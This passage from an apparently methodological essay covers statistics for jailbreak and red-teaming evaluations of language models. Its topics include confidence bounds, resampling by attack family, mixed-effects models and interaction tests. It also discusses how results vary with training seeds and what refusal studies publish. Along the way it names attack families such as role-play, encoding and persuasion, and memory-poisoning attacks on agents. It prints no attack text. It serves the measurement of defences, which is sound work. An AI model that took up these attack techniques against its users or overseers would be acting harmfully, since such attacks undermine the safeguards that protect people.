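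The effective size is only an approximation, and Kaur warns against putting it into the exact formulas for confidence bounds. If none of the 500 prompts succeeds, treating them as 20 independent prompts gives an upper bound of 14%. A beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from template to template, gives about 6.6% with the same $\rho$. Both are far above the 0.6% from treating all 500 as independent. With no successes, $\rho$ can't be estimated from the data, so the publisher would have to assume a value or estimate it from a similar experiment.

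### Resampling whole families

Near-copies also affect the margin of error around an average. One remedy is to resample by family. If a data set has 300 families, a program draws 300 of them at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the prompts in each family it draws, and recalculates the average. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the 95% confidence interval.

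Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) published such intervals in *MemPoison* for attacks that plant false information in an AI agent's memory so that the agent later acts on it. These attacks have little to do with refusal. A "family" here is a set of differently worded versions of one scenario. The benchmark has 1,227 cases, and the analysis by family covers 373 families. The team weighted each family equally and resampled the families 10,000 times.

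The best defence was the same with either weighting. It let 10.7% of attacks through when each case counted equally, and 9.1% when each family did. Further down the list, the weighting reversed the order of four defences. Their rates were between 27.3% and 28.1% when each case counted equally, and between 24.5% and 26.2% when each family did.

Some of the published intervals look too narrow. For the defence based on PromptGuard, the family-weighted rate is 26.07%, with an interval of 25.86% to 26.33%. With 373 families, an interval this narrow would require the families' rates to have a standard deviation of only about 2.3 points. But the average rate against this defence is 16% for the simplest type of attack and 31% for the type that waits for a trigger. Perhaps the team resampled something other than families for these rows.

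Resampling families makes sense only if there are many of them and they represent a wider range of attacks. With the publisher's three families, a resample has a 1 in 27 chance of picking role-play three times and the same chance of picking encoding three times, so the 95% interval for the equal-family mean runs from 2% to 60%. An interval that wide is a good reason not to generalise from three families to all others. But if the publisher only wants to know about these three, it should keep them fixed and resample the templates or requests within each.

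### Mixed models

A mixed-effects model can handle several kinds of clustering at once. For the publisher's defence, it could look like this:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{defence}} + \gamma_{\text{family}} + \delta_{\text{defence}\times\text{family}} + u_{\text{request}} + v_{\text{template}}.$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The Greek terms are fixed effects, which the study is meant to estimate. The terms *u* and *v* are random effects, which allow some requests to be easier and some templates stronger than others. Without them, the model would treat 50 uses of one template as 50 independent pieces of evidence.

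*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) compares four models that accept both text and images. Twenty-six people wrote 726 attack prompts, half with an image and half without. Each prompt with an image has a text-only partner that uses the same attack strategy, so the mix of strategies can't explain a difference between the two formats. Seventeen other people then gave 47,408 ratings to the 2,904 replies, about 16 per reply. The paper analyzes these ratings using a mixed model with the target model and the format as predictors and random effects for the rater and the prompt.

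The team recorded the attack strategy for every prompt but didn't include it as a predictor. Adding it and its interaction with the target model would have tested whether some models are weaker against particular strategies. The random effects may also miss some of the clustering. Anything unusual about a reply can affect all 16 of its ratings, and a random effect for the prompt doesn't fully capture this because each prompt has four different replies. The differences between models may therefore look more certain than they are.

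### Testing whether families differ

Suppose the publisher tests its defence on 200 role-play prompts and 200 encoding prompts, using the defence on half of each. Role-play attacks succeed 40% of the time without the defence and 25% with it, a difference that would be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.02). For encoding attacks, the rates are 40% and 30% (p ≈ 0.14). The publisher might conclude that the defence works on role-play and not on encoding.

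The data doesn't support that. The defence lowered one rate by 15 points and the other by 10, a difference of 5 points with a 95% interval from −13 to +23. To claim that a defence works better on one family than another, the publisher has to test this difference, which is called an interaction and is the $\delta$ term in the equation above. With two families of equal size, estimating an interaction as precisely as the average effect takes about four times as many prompts.

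Whether a defence's effect differs between families can depend on the scale. If a defence halved the odds of success in the earlier example, encoding would fall from 60% to 43% and role-play from 2% to 1%. The two families have the same reduction in odds, but the success rate falls by 17 percentage points for encoding and one point for role-play. Percentage points are better for working out how many attacks a defence stops. The publisher should pick the scale before it sees the results, because otherwise it can choose whether to find an interaction.

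Ten families make 45 pairs to compare. If the defence worked equally well on all ten, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about two false differences on average. A single test of whether the effect varies across families should come first, followed by pairwise comparisons corrected for the number of pairs.

### Redrawing the families

Even a label fixed in advance is one choice among several, so a study should repeat its main analysis with other family definitions. Chen and colleagues did this for their estimate of how well players repaired their defences. After a player had suffered a break-in and changed the defence, attacks from the same family succeeded less often. The table shows how much further their success rate fell for that player than for other defenders:

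| Texts belong to the same family if | Extra fall in success, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| their similarity is at least 0.5 | 16.5 | 6.2 to 29.0 |
| their similarity is at least 0.6 (main definition) | 24.5 | 13.3 to 36.2 |
| their similarity is at least 0.8 | 37.8 | 26.9 to 50.1 |
| they are identical | 47.4 | 35.9 to 60.9 |

The effect has the same direction under every definition, but its size varies nearly threefold. One likely reason is that players mainly blocked the text used in the break-in, and looser families include more attacks that the repair didn't cover. The definition also affects which break-ins the analysis can use. There are 203 under the main definition and 126 when families contain only identical texts. It is therefore safer to conclude that repairs helped than that they lowered success by 24.5 points.

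Leaving out one family at a time is another useful check. Five families made up 45% of the weight in the main estimate, but dropping any one of them gave results between 22.1 and 29.5 points.

The publisher could relabel its jailbreak prompts using a published scheme that classifies persuasion or translation differently. If encoding ranks highest only when translation is a separate family, the paper should report that.

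### The same training, a different weak spot

Most jailbreak studies test one copy of each model, so they can't measure how much the results depend on that copy, however many prompts they use. Chang and colleagues measured this with 150 small models of one billion parameters each. They started with 25 sets of training data and, for each set, three models whose pretraining (the long initial training on text) used different random seeds. They then gave each of these 75 base models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, and sampled 20 replies from every resulting model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

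For each pair of models, they calculated the correlation between non-refusal rates on individual prompts, correcting for the noise from having only 20 replies per prompt. Two models built on the same base model had a correlation of 0.984. Two models from separate pretraining runs on the same data had a correlation of 0.811, barely higher than the 0.779 for models trained on different data. They also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed on other hardware. Models from these runs had a correlation of only 0.844 with each other and with those from the original run.

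Rankings of attacks were more consistent between models with the same base than between models from separate pretraining runs. The best of 91 templates on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of pairs with the same base, but in only 27% of pairs from separate pretraining runs. If one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed on the other in 25.3% of comparisons across pretraining runs. With a lead of more than 20 points, it still reversed in 8.9%.

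The study's results are for individual templates with 5 to 24 prompts each, not for attack families. A family's average covers many templates and may be more stable, but the study doesn't test that. The study also measures only whether models refuse, and its judge missed so many refusals that an audit lowered the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. Human labels for four of the models showed the same pattern, so the judge's mistakes probably don't explain it. We don't know whether the pattern holds for much larger models.

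The publisher can rely on its results for the model it tested but should repeat the test after retraining. A researcher who claims that a type of training data makes models weak against role-play needs several pretraining runs. In this study, comparing one model from each of two data sets put their overall non-refusal rates in the wrong order in 23.4% of cases, judged by each data set's six-model average.

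### What refusal studies publish

The next table shows what five studies of refusal report for each group of attacks. The studies are examples, not a representative sample.

| Study | Groups of attacks | Counts per group | Results per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirch and colleagues | 35 methods | Yes, 300 requests each | Yes, for held-out methods |
| Ball and colleagues | Methods | Yes, 20 successful prompts each | By the method that supplied the vector |
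| Chowdhury and colleagues | 4 role-play wrappers | Yes | Yes |
| Chang and colleagues | 91 templates | As a range, 5 to 24 prompts | Main results compare models; labels for every prompt are public |
| Van Doren and Ford | 6 strategies and "other" | Yes, 14 to 254 prompts | Results by model and format only |

Zhao et al. and Chua et al. also report their measurements separately for each attack. Most of their groups are single methods, templates or wrappers, so a reader who wants a result for a whole family has to combine the measurements and choose how to weight them.

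In Van Doren and Ford's data, role-play makes up 254 of the 726 prompts, or 35%. They report that about 62% of replies from the weakest model, Pixtral 12B, were harmful. A reader can't tell whether that figure would hold for a data set with less role-play.

### Cost, small groups and favourable splits

A full table with 100 requests, ten families and five templates per family requires each model to answer 5,000 prompts, before any repeats or controls. But a team can often learn more from the same number of prompts by distributing them differently. If the publisher had divided its 1,000 prompts equally among the three families and found the same success rates, the margin for the equal-family mean would have shrunk from ±4.8 to ±2.1 points. The margin for the original mix of 80% role-play, 15% persuasion and 5% encoding would have stayed at about ±1.3 points, because the publisher can apply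 those weights afterwards. So a team that writes its own prompts gains little here from uneven counts, even if it only wants the pooled rate.

Some families will stay small because few such attacks exist or each takes hours to run. A mixed model can treat families as random effects and pull the estimates for small ones towards the overall average. This reduces noise but also makes a real weakness look milder, so the study should report raw counts next to the adjusted estimates. Merging small families is reasonable if the team sets the rule for it beforehand, though the merged group's result may mean little. Van Doren and Ford's "other" group has 14 prompts, some of which combine several strategies. Even if none of the 14 had worked, the true success rate could be as high as 19%.

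Registering the family definition limits a team's freedom to pick a favourable split. But a team that already knows its model's weaknesses could register a scheme that hides them, for instance by merging a family the model handles badly into a large one it handles well. Using someone else's published scheme makes this harder.

The best protection is to publish the result for every prompt, so that other researchers can group the prompts into families differently. This doesn't require publishing the attacks. Chang and colleagues released their judge's labels with an identifier and a source for each prompt, but left out the prompt texts and the replies.
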